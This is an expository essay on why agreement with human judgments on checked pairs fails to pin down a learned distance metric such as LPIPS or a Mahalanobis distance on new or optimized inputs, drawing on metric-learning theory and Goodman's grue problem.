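# Why agreement on observed pairs underdetermines a learned metric off distribution

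## Learned distance functions and how people check them

A distance function takes two items and returns a number for how different they are. Search engines rank documents by such a number, and clustering programs use it to group data. Sometimes people have a distance in mind that they cannot write down, so they train a program on examples until its output matches their judgments well enough. The trained program is a learned metric, and the distance they had in mind is the intended metric.

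Developers train a photo-restoration program by blurring or compressing clean photographs and teaching the program to turn each damaged copy into an image close to the original. Training works by reducing a number that measures how far each output is from its original. Pixel-by-pixel error is one such number, but Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, note that developers train and evaluate restoration models with perceptual measures, which aim to track how different two images look to a person. The most accurate of these are usually learned. When developers use a learned metric, a restoration counts as faithful if its distance from the original under that metric is small, regardless of how it looks to a person.

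### Why people train a distance instead of writing one

Pixel error is easy to define but is often a poor measure of how different two images look. Blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. Saini and colleagues give an example from TID2013, a collection of distorted images with human quality scores. For one photograph, the strongest JPEG compression and the strongest colour noise cause almost the same pixel error, yet the compressed version has a mean human score of 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47, where higher is better. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, use an extreme example, black-and-white patterns, as a test. Swapping black and white changes every pixel as much as possible, so pixel error puts the swapped copy farther from the original than any other image, although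 the shapes are the same.

More careful formulas have the same problem. SSIM, a standard one, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a large collection of human similarity judgments, where it agreed with people 63.1% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel error. The collection contains many shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a formula is hard to find because perceived similarity depends on the joint arrangement of many pixels and on context, and may not even obey the rules of a distance. A red circle, for example, resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) describes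 tuning a metric by hand as difficult and tedious in general, not only for images.

### Metrics, pseudometrics and feature maps

In mathematics a metric is a function $d$ that meets four conditions for all items $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y) \ge 0$ (non-negativity);
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$ (symmetry);
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$ (the triangle inequality: a direct route is never longer than a detour);
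- $d(x,y) = 0$ exactly when $x = y$.

Learned metrics often fail the condition that different items lie at a nonzero distance from each other. *Learning Similarity Metrics for Numerical Simulations* (Kohl, Um and Thuerey, 2020) replaces it with the weaker condition that every item lies at distance zero from itself, so its function is a pseudometric, in which two different items may also lie at distance zero. In a learned metric, a feature map $\varphi$, usually a neural network, turns each input into a vector, and a fixed formula then measures the distance between the vectors, for example $d(x,y) = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(y) \rVert$. Non-negativity, symmetry and the triangle inequality carry over from the vectors to the inputs whatever $\varphi$ is. A nonzero distance between different inputs would also require $\varphi$ to send them to different vectors, and a network that compresses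 its input cannot do that for all inputs.

The simplest trainable case is the Mahalanobis distance, $d_M(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M (x-y)}$, where the matrix $M$ weights the directions in which $x$ and $y$ can differ. $M$ was originally the inverse covariance of the data, but metric learning fits it by training. If $M$ is factored as $L^\top L$, then $d_M$ is the Euclidean distance after the linear feature map $x \mapsto Lx$. If $M$ gives the first coordinate weight 1 and the second weight 0, the distance between (3, 1) and (3, 7) is zero.

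Image metrics can discard much of their input this way. The main term of the metric that Saini and colleagues built keeps at most 64 numbers for every image patch of 588 pixel values, so for very small changes, at least 89% of the directions in pixel space leave that term unchanged. Some of this loss is desirable because people also overlook many pixel changes. But a feature map yields a valid pseudometric whether it discards invisible noise or the eyes in a portrait, so satisfying the axioms is no evidence that a learned metric is close to the intended one.

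### Training on human judgments

That evidence has to come from labels. Bellet and colleagues describe two common forms. A labelled pair is two items marked similar or dissimilar; in face recognition, two photographs of the same person make a similar pair. A triplet records that $x$ should be closer to $y$ than to $z$. Training searches for the parameters that violate the fewest labels, usually with an added penalty that favours simple solutions. For a triplet, a typical rule requires $d^2(x,z)$ to exceed $d^2(x,y)$ by at least 1 and penalises any shortfall.

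People produce triplets most easily by forced choice. They see a reference and two candidates and must pick the candidate closer to the reference, without having to put a number on any difference. Zhang and colleagues trained LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a widely used metric, on judgments of this kind. They cut patches of 64 by 64 pixels from photographs and distorted each patch in two ways, using blur, noise, colour shifts, warps, compression, combinations of these, and the artefacts of 96 small neural networks. Online workers then chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. Including judgments of outputs from real image-processing programs, the collection holds about 484,000 judgments.

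LPIPS computes the distance between two patches as follows.

1. Run both through a neural network with earlier training in classifying photographs, and keep the activations of several layers. Each layer holds a grid of positions, with many channels at each position.
2. At every position, rescale the activations to unit length.
3. Subtract one patch's activations from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, and square the result.
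4. Sum over channels, average over positions, and add up the layers.

As a formula, with $\hat{y}^l$ and $\hat{y}_0^l$ for the rescaled activations in layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the height and width of its grid, and $w_l$ for the channel weights,

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The lightest version fits only the channel weights to human judgments. There are 1,472 of these weights when the underlying network is VGG, a standard image classifier. A small auxiliary network uses the distances from the reference to the two candidates to predict the person's choice $h$, and its prediction $\hat{h}$ lies between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss $-h \log \hat{h} - (1-h)\log(1-\hat{h})$, which is large when a confident prediction is wrong. Training also keeps the channel weights from falling below zero, because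 a negative weight would make the distance between two images shrink as their difference in that channel grew.

Because of the squaring in step 3, LPIPS breaks the triangle inequality, as *Smooth image-to-image translations with latent space interpolations* (2022) points out. For example, if three images have features at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance between the outer two is 4, while the squared distances from each to the middle one add up to only 2. This does not affect rankings, because the square root of the total is a pseudometric and puts all pairs in the same order. The same is true of the squared Mahalanobis distances in *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018).

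Zhang and colleagues compared LPIPS with five human choices for each test triplet. If four of the five people picked one candidate, a metric that ranked it closer scored 80% on that triplet. People often disagree, so a typical person scores only 73.9%. Three image classifiers, used as feature maps without training on human judgments, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and learning the channel weights raised their scores to between 69.2% and 70.0%. Most of the gain over pixel error therefore comes from the classifier, and only a percentage point or two comes from the human labels.

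Fitting more of the network did not always help. With AlexNet, an older classifier, retraining the whole network instead of only the channel weights raised agreement from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion in the training data. But agreement fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real programs such as deblurring tools. The differences are small, but only the second test resembles the restorer's job.

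### Does learning remove the difficulty?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated how much a distance function can resolve. One sceptic argued that reducing a hard conceptual problem to "define the right distance" often makes no progress. The distance has to be precise enough for mathematics and still satisfy many vague wishes. Deciding which differences matter also depends partly on values, so defining the distance can be as hard as defining the values.

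The sceptic's own failed attempt counted two mathematical proofs as similar when a chain of small edits led from one to the other and every stage was still a valid proof. By this definition, a long proof A is similar to a one-line proof B of the same theorem, even if they share no ideas. Appending B to A is a small edit, and A can then be deleted bit by bit until only B remains.

Other researchers replied that the problem is hand-coding. Face recognition systems, for example, work well with a distance between photographs of faces that is learned without anyone hand-coding it. A more cautious respondent conceded that a good distance is not much easier to specify than a good training objective, and left open how far large amounts of data can make up for weak guidance. The sceptic accepted that learned distances solve some practical problems and limited the claim to distances that someone must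 specify in full.

The reply is right about faces, but faces are a favourable case because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and developers can collect as many correct labels as they can afford. When the differences that matter depend on values, every label is a judgment, and some pairs are too strange or complicated for people to judge reliably. People don't have to write a learned distance function themselves, but they still have to check whether it is right.

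Some proposals in AI safety need distances of this harder kind. To limit an agent's side effects, designers might penalise it by the distance between the world after it acts and the world as it would have been otherwise. An agent that knocks over a bucket of water moves a huge number of molecules, while one that leaks a password changes a few bits on a few computers. A useful distance would have to put the leak farther from the undisturbed world than the spill.

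Imitation is another use of distance functions. An AI system that copies a person in every respect wastes effort on details nobody cares about, so *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) proposes scores that give some aspects of behaviour more weight. In the simplest version, a person answers a question with a number, and the system fits a bell curve to such answers and imitates the person by drawing numbers from it. This matches the mean and spread of the answers but ignores everything else. If someone answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the mean is 50, and the imitator will often write numbers near 50, which that person never writes. A score based only on mean and spread puts the two behaviours at distance zero, like the two points under the Mahalanobis distance above. jessicat leaves open whether such scores are safe, since a system that departs from how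 a human would do a task may be acting dangerously.

### Two questions about an unseen pair

Suppose the restorer's developers have checked their metric on thousands of pairs and now meet a new one. They can run the program to find the distance the metric assigns, but no program computes the distance it should assign, which depends on the intended metric. They can ask people about the new pair or rely on the earlier agreement. That agreement is a weaker guide than it looks, because many different distance functions may agree on every pair checked so far.

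How far we can reasonably rely on a learned metric for a new pair depends on where the pair comes from. Checked pairs are those on which someone has already compared the metric with human judgment, such as a photograph patch and its blurred copy in the dataset behind LPIPS. Inputs are off distribution if the process that supplied the checked pairs would rarely or never produce them.

A novel input is an off-distribution input that nobody selected for its score. For example, a camera might move between two shots, so that a small pattern on a plain background appears in a different place. Sjögren and colleagues made images of this kind by hand and measured the distance from each original to its shifted copy, to six plain coloured images and to one image of random pixels. With the usual method, which compares deep features position by position, at least one of those seven images was always closer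 to the original than the shifted copy was. They used pretrained networks without the learned weights of LPIPS, but LPIPS also compares position by position. Saini and colleagues report that LPIPS itself does worse on larger images, with the correlation between its VGG version and human scores on TID2013 dropping from 0.757 to 0.661 when the image resolution doubles.

An optimized input is one that a person or program selects or constructs for its score. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took forced-choice triplets on which all the human judges had agreed. They imperceptibly altered the preferred candidate, following the metric's gradient (the direction of pixel change that moves the score fastest), until the metric ranked the other candidate closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable to attacks of this general kind. Their search increased the distance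 assigned to a good image, whereas training a restorer uses the same gradients to decrease the distance. Every image the restorer produces therefore comes from a program that was repeatedly adjusted to reduce that distance.

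## Why many distance functions fit the same checked pairs

Suppose the restorer's developers have a metric that matches people's judgments on every pair they have checked. The argument that this agreement does not determine the distances for unchecked pairs has four premises.

1. The developers have checked only finitely many pairs.
2. The class of functions that their training could have produced contains many that pass all of these checks.
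3. Some of these functions assign different distances to pairs on which the developers will use the metric.
4. The checks alone give no reason to prefer one of these functions to another, because all of them pass.

If the premises hold, passing the checks does not show that the metric is right where the developers will use it. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The consistent set contains the functions in the class that agree with every checked pair.

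The first premise is hard to dispute. A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 values, each with 256 levels, so there are about $10^{29{,}592}$ different patches. The dataset behind LPIPS covers only a tiny fraction of them. The fourth premise follows from the definition of the consistent set, but it concerns only the checks, and people may have other grounds for choosing a function, such as its simplicity or its weights. The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises, and whether they hold depends on the class of distance functions considered.

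If two metrics assign the same distance to every checked pair, even exact, error-free reports of those distances could not distinguish them. Real checks give vaguer answers about the same pairs, so they cannot distinguish the metrics either.

### Filling in a missing distance

Suppose the class contains every pseudometric, and we have measured $d(A,B)=3$ and $d(B,C)=5$ but not $d(A,C)$. The triangle inequality requires $d(A,C) \le 3+5 = 8$. It also requires $5 \le 3 + d(A,C)$, so $d(A,C)$ is at least 2. The remaining inequality, $3 \le 5 + d(A,C)$, always holds. Every value from 2 to 8 therefore gives a valid metric on the three points, so $A$ could be closer to $C$ than to $B$, as it is at 2, or more than twice as far from $C$ as from $B$, as it is at 8.

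Further checks can narrow the range. If an item $D$ lies at distance 4 from $A$ and 1 from $C$, then $d(A,C)$ must lie between 3 and 5. Checks on other pairs fix the missing distance only when the upper and lower limits are equal. If instead an item $E$ lies at distance 10 from $A$ and 2 from $C$, then $d(A,C)$ is at least 8, and the route through $B$ already limits it to at most 8. The limits are equal here because $A$, $B$, $C$ and $E$ behave like four points in order on a straight line, and developers cannot count on their pictures doing so.

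### Distances to a new input

$A$ and $C$ each had one measured distance to $B$, but a novel input $P$ may have none. Suppose people have measured all three distances among the old items: 3 between $A$ and $B$, 5 between $B$ and $C$, and 6 between $A$ and $C$. Write $f(A)$, $f(B)$ and $f(C)$ for the distances from $P$. Petrunin (2020), in *Pure metric geometry*, gives the exact condition for such a list to be possible. For all old items $x$ and $y$,

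$$|f(x)-f(y)| \;\le\; d(x,y) \;\le\; f(x)+f(y).$$

The condition is necessary because of the triangle inequality. It is also sufficient, because every new triangle has $P$ and two old items as corners, and the condition ensures that the inequality holds for each side. Mathematicians call a function that meets the condition a Katětov function. *Geometries for Groups* (2025) notes that Katětov studied the space of all such functions to build universal metric spaces.

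The list (1, 3, 6) meets the condition, as do (4, 4, 4) and (1000, 1000, 1000). The list (1, 1, 5) fails because $A$ and $B$ are 3 apart and the route through $P$ would have length 2. Adding the same positive amount to every entry of a valid list gives another valid list, since the differences stay the same and the sums grow. Checks among old inputs, however many, therefore place no upper limit on the distance to a new one, though they do place a lower limit. Since $A$ and $C$ are 6 apart, $P$ must be at least 3 away from at least one of them.

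Measuring the distance from $P$ to one item limits its distances to the others. If $f(A)=1$, then $f(B)$ must lie between 2 and 4, and $f(C)$ between 5 and 7. A partial list of distances can always be completed because, as *Subgroups of isometries of Urysohn-Katetov metric spaces of uncountable density* (2010) states, every Katětov function on part of a metric space extends to the whole space. One extension assigns each remaining item the length of the shortest route through a measured one, which here gives 4 for $B$ and 7 for $C$. Each range is at most twice as wide as the measured distance, so a comparison with a close item narrows the ranges for the other distances more than a comparison with a remote one.

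### Networks that agree on every checked input

Training searches only the functions that the network can compute, not all pseudometrics. But if the network has room for some extra units, many of these functions still fit the checked pairs.

Let $\varphi$ be the trained feature map, with $d(x,y)=\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\rVert$, and let $S$ be the finite set of inputs that appear in checked pairs. Take any function $g$ that sends inputs to vectors of the same length as $\varphi$ does and is zero on all of $S$. Then define

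$$d_g(x,y) = \lVert (\varphi(x)+g(x)) - (\varphi(y)+g(y)) \rVert .$$

The function $d_g$ is still a pseudometric because $\varphi+g$ is a feature map. In a checked pair, both inputs belong to $S$, where $g$ is zero, so $d_g(x,y)=d(x,y)$. For an unchecked input $u$, $g(u)$ can be any vector, so $\varphi+g$ can send $u$ to any point in the feature space.

For example, suppose the features are single numbers, two checked images have features 0 and 3, and a new image $u$ has feature 1. The original metric puts $u$ at distances 1 and 2 from the checked images. If $g(u)=9$, the distances become 10 and 7. If $g(u)=-1$, they become 0 and 3, so $u$ counts as identical to the first image. The distance between the two checked images is 3 in all three cases.

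An ordinary network can compute such a term. Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Write $\lVert x-u\rVert_1$ for the sum of the absolute differences between the pixel values of $x$ and $u$, choose $r$ smaller than this sum for the checked input nearest to $u$, and set

$$g(x) = v\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\lVert x-u\rVert_1}{r}\right).$$

The function equals the vector $v$ at $u$, shrinks to zero at distance $r$ from $u$, and stays zero beyond that, where all the checked inputs lie. Since $|t|=\max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$, the network needs two units for each pixel value and one more for the outer maximum, or 24,577 for a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels. A developer could add one such function for each new input. Setting $g(x)$ to $v$ times the distance from $x$ to the nearest checked input would instead move every unchecked input at once.

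The construction proves that these functions exist, but not that ordinary training would find one, which depends on inductive bias. It also fails for function classes that don't allow extra units. For example, the lightest version of LPIPS can adjust only its channel weights, so adding a bump would produce a function outside the class.

### Directions that no checked pair covers

Even a very small class can leave distances open if the checked pairs are too much alike. Consider Mahalanobis distances on two coordinates, the amount of blur in an image and the amount of colour shift. Suppose every checked pair differs only in blur, by some amount $t$, and people report the distance as $|t|$. The matrix

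$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{diag}(1,c)$$

gives $\sqrt{1\cdot t^2 + c\cdot 0^2} = |t|$ for each of these pairs, whatever value $c \ge 0$ has. Two images that differ by 1 in colour shift and not at all in blur lie at distance $\sqrt{c}$, which is 0 if $c=0$ and 10 if $c=100$. A million more pairs that differ only in blur would leave $c$ just as open.

The checks also don't determine the matrix's off-diagonal entry $b$, which governs how the two changes combine. Any $b$ with $b^2 \le c$ fits all the checks and keeps every squared distance nonnegative. For example, if $c=1$ and one image has 1 more blur and 1 less colour shift than another, their squared distance is $2-2b$. The distance between them is then 0 if $b=1$ and 2 if $b=-1$.

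*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this result for triplet data. Training fits a linear map $L$, limited in size, that is applied to the output of a fixed feature map, which may have infinitely many dimensions. If one $L$ achieves the lowest training loss, so does any other $L$ within the limit that acts the same way on the observed features. The features of $n$ inputs span at most $n$ dimensions, so an infinite-dimensional feature space always has directions orthogonal to all of them. The paper's analysis uses the solution that ignores those directions, which corresponds to $c=0$ above. This choice simplifies the mathematics, but other choices would fit the data equally well.

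### What forced choices leave open

Most human data on image similarity come from forced choices, which show which of two distances is smaller but not by how much. An accurate judge asked whether $A$ or $C$ is closer to a reference picks $A$ whether the distances are 3 and 5, 1 and 100, or 4.9 and 5. Even perfect answers to every possible triplet would not recover the distances, because doubling them all, or taking the square root of each, changes no answer and still gives a pseudometric. Developers can rank restorations of the same photograph without knowing the actual distances, but they need them if they reject every restoration farther than some threshold from its original.

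Labels of "close" and "far" also leave the metric underdetermined. In *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels*, Alishahi, Little and Phillips (2023) count a pair as far if its squared Mahalanobis distance, defined by a matrix $M$, is at least a threshold $\tau$. They prove that even error-free labels for every possible pair determine only the ratio $M/\tau$, so doubling both $M$ and $\tau$ leaves every label unchanged.

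Which distance functions fit also depends on the answers people can choose from. In *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries*, Kumar and Dasgupta (2024) let people answer that one item is closer, that the other is, or that the two are equally far. If people could answer only "at most as far" or "at least as far", even an uninformative function that puts every two different items at distance 1 would agree with all their answers.

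Kumar and Dasgupta show that $n^2 \log_2 n$ well-chosen questions with three-way answers are enough to predict all triplet answers among $n$ items. Their method takes each item in turn as the reference, sorts the others by distance from it, and uses each item's place in the order as its new distance. The resulting distance function gives the correct answer for every triplet but discards the original distances. It need not be symmetric, since $y$ can be the nearest item to $x$ while $x$ is the fifth nearest to $y$.

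People's disagreements can restore some of the missing information. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, people choose the nearer item more reliably the larger the gap. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use a version in which the probability of choosing $x_k$ over $x_j$ as the item closer to $x_i$ is

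$$\frac{e^{d^2(x_i,x_j)}}{e^{d^2(x_i,x_j)}+e^{d^2(x_i,x_k)}} .$$

If the squared distances are equal, people split evenly. If they differ by 1, about 73% choose the nearer item, and if they differ by 2, about 88% do. Repeated answers therefore show the size of the differences between squared distances as well as their order. But the size depends on the formula, and a different curve would convert the same 73% into a different value.

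### Classes small enough to fix the metric

Premise 2 fails if the class is small and the checks suit it. A Mahalanobis distance on $k$ coordinates has a symmetric matrix with $k(k+1)/2$ free entries. Each exact measurement of a squared distance gives one linear equation in these entries, so $k(k+1)/2$ suitable measurements determine them all. To obtain suitable ones, measure a pair that differs by 1 in coordinate $i$ alone, for each $i$, and then a pair that differs by 1 in both $i$ and $j$, for each two coordinates. The measurements of the first kind give the diagonal entries $M_{ii}$ directly, and the others give

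$$M_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d^2(e_i+e_j) - M_{ii} - M_{jj}\right),$$

where $d^2(e_i+e_j)$ is the squared distance for a difference of 1 in both coordinates.

With two coordinates, three measurements determine the matrix $M$. If the squared distance is 1 for a difference of 1 in the first coordinate, 4 for a difference of 1 in the second and 7 for both together, then $M_{12} = (7-1-4)/2 = 1$. No other matrix fits these measurements, so $M$ gives the distance between any other pair, however far apart, without further checks. For example, a pair that differs by 3 in the first coordinate and by −2 in the second has squared distance $9 - 12 + 16 = 13$.

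The number of measurements needed to fix the distance function grows quickly with the number of input values. A Mahalanobis distance on the 12,288 raw values of a colour patch has about 75.5 million free entries. The measured pairs must also differ in enough directions, since any number of measurements along the first axis would fix only one entry.

A larger difficulty is that the one remaining function is right only if the intended metric belongs to the class. Suppose each item is described by a single number, and people see two items as more different the farther apart their numbers are, up to a difference of 10. All larger differences look the same to them. The intended metric is then $\min(|x-y|, 10)$. One check on a pair that differs by 1 fixes the Mahalanobis distance as $|x-y|$, and this function passes every further check on pairs that differ by 10 or less. For a pair that differs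 by 50, it gives 50 where the intended metric gives 10. Finding a function that passes the checks therefore does not show that its class contains the intended metric, although a class must be wrong if none of its functions pass.

### Recovering a metric from noisy answers

Several theorems extend this counting argument to human labels with errors. Alishahi and colleagues assume that the intended metric is a Mahalanobis distance and that random noise of a known type shifts each squared distance before the person compares it with the threshold. They also assume that the differences between paired items have a probability density over the whole space of possible differences. Under these assumptions, they prove that only the true matrix and threshold, measured in units of the noise, minimize the expected loss. The blur example violates the last assumption because differences confined to one axis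 have no density on the plane.

The density can be concentrated in a very small ball around zero, since a quadratic formula's values on a ball determine it everywhere. The theorem thus covers pairs a thousand times farther apart than any in the data. Nobody has collected judgments at such distances, so the extrapolation depends on the assumption that the intended metric is a Mahalanobis distance. Assumptions about the class can even replace human judgments. In *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning*, Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard (2022) estimate shortest-path distances along a curved surface from sample points alone, provided that the surface is smooth enough and does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself.

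Alishahi and colleagues guarantee an expected loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, using a number of labels that grows roughly as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ for $k$ coordinates. They note that a matrix with nearly minimal loss could still be far from the true one, so they also bound its error in squared distances, relative to the threshold and averaged over the data. This average barely constrains the error in directions where the data hardly vary. If checked pairs typically differ by 0.01 in colour shift, changing $c$ from 0 to 100 changes their squared distances by only about 0.01. For a new pair that differs by 10 in colour shift, the same change raises the distance from 0 to 100.

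Olson and colleagues work on individual fairness, the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly, which requires a metric on people. They describe turning ideas of similarity into a formal distance as ill-posed "without further context". They add context by assuming a Mahalanobis distance with a low-rank matrix, so that only a few combinations of features matter, and experts whose triplet answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that after $T$ training steps on answers about $n$ people, the error in the estimated matrix is at most a constant times $e^{-T} + 1/n$. The theorem also requires data in which every candidate matrix of this rank would make some triplet distances differ noticeably. This again excludes the blur example, because a matrix that responds only to colour shift would make all the distances zero.

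The training data in this theorem include a fixed fraction of all possible triplets, so doubling the number of people halves the $1/n$ term but multiplies the number of answers by about eight. In the experiments with synthetic data, 120 people had 20 features each and every triplet had a 50% chance of inclusion, which gives about 840,000 answers for a matrix with 210 free entries. The estimates converged quickly to the true matrix, and classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated metric scored almost the same under the true one, with differences of at most 0.60%. But Olson and colleagues generated the true matrix at random and simulated all the answers from the model, even for the datasets with real people's features. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether human experts satisfy those assumptions.

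Tatli and colleagues prove a weaker result under weaker assumptions about coverage. The expected loss of their learned metric exceeds the best possible loss in the class by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of random triplets. With $k$ ordinary coordinates, about $k^2$ triplets are enough for good predictions. The result doesn't require data in every direction because it guarantees good predictions only for new triplets from the same source. In the blur example, every matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,c)$ would satisfy this guarantee equally well, including those that are badly wrong about colour.

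### Limiting how fast the distance can change

Developers who do not want to assume a formula as specific as the Mahalanobis distance can make the weaker assumption that small changes to an input change its distances only a little. A Lipschitz bound makes this precise by requiring $d(a,b) \le K\lVert a-b\rVert$ for all inputs $a$ and $b$, where $\lVert a-b\rVert$ is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values and $K$ is a fixed number.

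Suppose someone has checked the pair $(x,y)$, and a new pair $(u,v)$ comes along. Let $\rho = \lVert u-x\rVert + \lVert v-y\rVert$ be the total pixel distance between the new pair and the checked one. Using the triangle inequality twice,

$$d(u,v) \le d(u,x)+d(x,y)+d(y,v) \le d(x,y)+K\rho .$$

Swapping the two pairs gives $d(u,v) \ge d(x,y) - K\rho$. Any two pseudometrics that agree on $(x,y)$ and obey the bound therefore differ on $(u,v)$ by at most $2K\rho$.

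When $K=1$ and the checked distance is 3, the new distance lies between 2.9 and 3.1 if $\rho=0.1$, between 2 and 4 if $\rho=1$, and between 0 and 6 if $\rho=3$. For larger $\rho$, the check gives no positive lower limit, and its upper limit keeps rising until it exceeds $K\lVert u-v\rVert$, the limit that holds without any check. Similarly, a Lipschitz bound on the feature map allows the network's added bumps to be tall only far from the checked inputs.

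The limit is useful for new images that resemble checked ones pixel by pixel, but many new images do not, even when people see a resemblance. The swapped black-and-white patterns are an extreme case. At 64 by 64 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, a pattern and its swapped copy are $\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 111$ apart. A small $K$ would tighten the limit, but it might also exclude the intended metric, because people sometimes care a lot about a change to a few pixels, such as the pupils in a portrait.

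Kumar and Dasgupta show that a learner that can choose its questions can use smoothness to extend distance comparisons from a finite set of inputs to other inputs. They assume error-free answers, the triangle inequality, and a smoothness condition that includes the Lipschitz bound as a special case. Their method selects a cover, a finite set of inputs such that every possible input lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. It then learns the order of all distances within the cover and treats every other input as if it were its nearest cover point. Under the Lipschitz bound, this substitution changes each distance by at most $2K\varepsilon$, so it cannot reverse a comparison between two distances that differ by more than $4K\varepsilon$.

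This guarantee holds for every input in the space, including novel and optimized ones, but the number of questions grows very quickly with the dimension. For example, if $K=1$, input coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and the metric must get every comparison right when the distances differ by more than 0.4, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. With two coordinates, 64 cover points and about 25,000 questions suffice. With ten coordinates, the cover needs at least 3.9 billion points, and the number of questions in the guarantee rises to about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

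A fixed margin of 0.4 is also a poor standard for a restorer, whose candidates may all lie close to the original. If one restoration is at distance 0.01 and another is at 0.3, the second is 30 times as far from the original, yet the guarantee does not cover this comparison. For such cases, Kumar and Dasgupta fit a separate Mahalanobis distance around each cover point, which requires a finer cover and more questions at every point. Both approaches require someone to answer questions about every region of the input space. For images, most of that space looks like television static, which people may be unable to compare reliably.

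## What could make one distance function the intended one

Calling one function in the consistent set the intended metric assumes that something determines the right answer for a pair nobody has considered. It might be a fact about the people who judge or about the items they compare. Philosophers have debated versions of this assumption for decades, mostly in work on prediction, resemblance and meaning.

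### Grue and a colour distance to go with it

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". Choose a future date $t$. A thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations predict different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$.

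A distance can have the same defect. Describe colours by their angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. The ordinary colour distance $d(x,y)$ is the smaller angle between the hues $h(x)$ and $h(y)$, so two emeralds lie at distance 0, and an emerald and a sapphire at distance 120. Now define a second hue,

$$h'(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if someone examines } x \text{ before } t,\\ 360^\circ - h(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

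and let $d'(x,y)$ be the smaller angle between $h'(x)$ and $h'(y)$. The function $d'$ is a pseudometric because it measures distance after a feature map, and it equals $d$ for all items examined so far. But an emerald that someone first examines after $t$ has $h' = 240^\circ$. It lies at distance 120 from the old emeralds and at distance 0 from the old sapphires.

Reflecting the wheel preserves angles, so $d$ and $d'$ give the same distance between two new items. They can differ only when an old item is compared with a new one. A worse choice would be to set $h'$ to 0 for every new item, which would let a restorer tint a new photograph any colour without increasing the distance.

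Goodman argued that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary. This is a reply to the objection that $d'$ is contrived because its definition mentions a date and the definition of $d$ does not. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", because a green thing is grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. Likewise, defining $h$ in terms of $h'$ requires a date, because $h(x)$ equals $h'(x)$ before $t$ and $360^\circ - h'(x)$ afterwards.

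Richard Swinburne answered that people can see whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue without knowing whether anyone examined it before $t$. For the same reason, a network that receives only pixels cannot compute $d'$. But his test does not exclude a distance that changes with something visible, such as a texture missing from every checked photograph.

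Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, and he held that this history makes "green" the right word to project onto new cases. Entrenchment counts against $d'$, but it helps less when two familiar standards, such as colour and shape, diverge.

### Similarity needs a respect

Treating new pairs similarly to old ones does not avoid the problem, because it requires a standard of similarity between pairs, which is what developers are looking for. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his early 1970s essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", illustrates this with a graph on which several measured points lie on a straight line. A new point on the line resembles them in that respect, but any other new point also resembles them, because some curve passes through it and all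 the old ones. Goodman concludes that the future will certainly resemble the past in some way, so we cannot predict anything from the principle that it will.

Counting shared properties does not help either. Goodman treats each property as the class of things that have it. If the universe contains only $a$, $b$ and $c$, then $a$ and $b$ both belong to $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$, while $a$ and $c$ both belong to $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. Every pair shares exactly two properties. Among $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, and each has $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. A distance that counts unshared properties therefore puts any two different objects at distance $2^{n-1}$, which is as uninformative as putting them all at distance 1.

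Most of these classes interest no one. The blog Evolving Thoughts pairs Goodman's essay with a passage from Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Protagoras grants that even white resembles black in some way, but objects that it is unfair to call things alike because of one small point in common. We could count only important properties, or weight properties by importance, but Goodman objects that importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot compares them by weight and the owners by destination.

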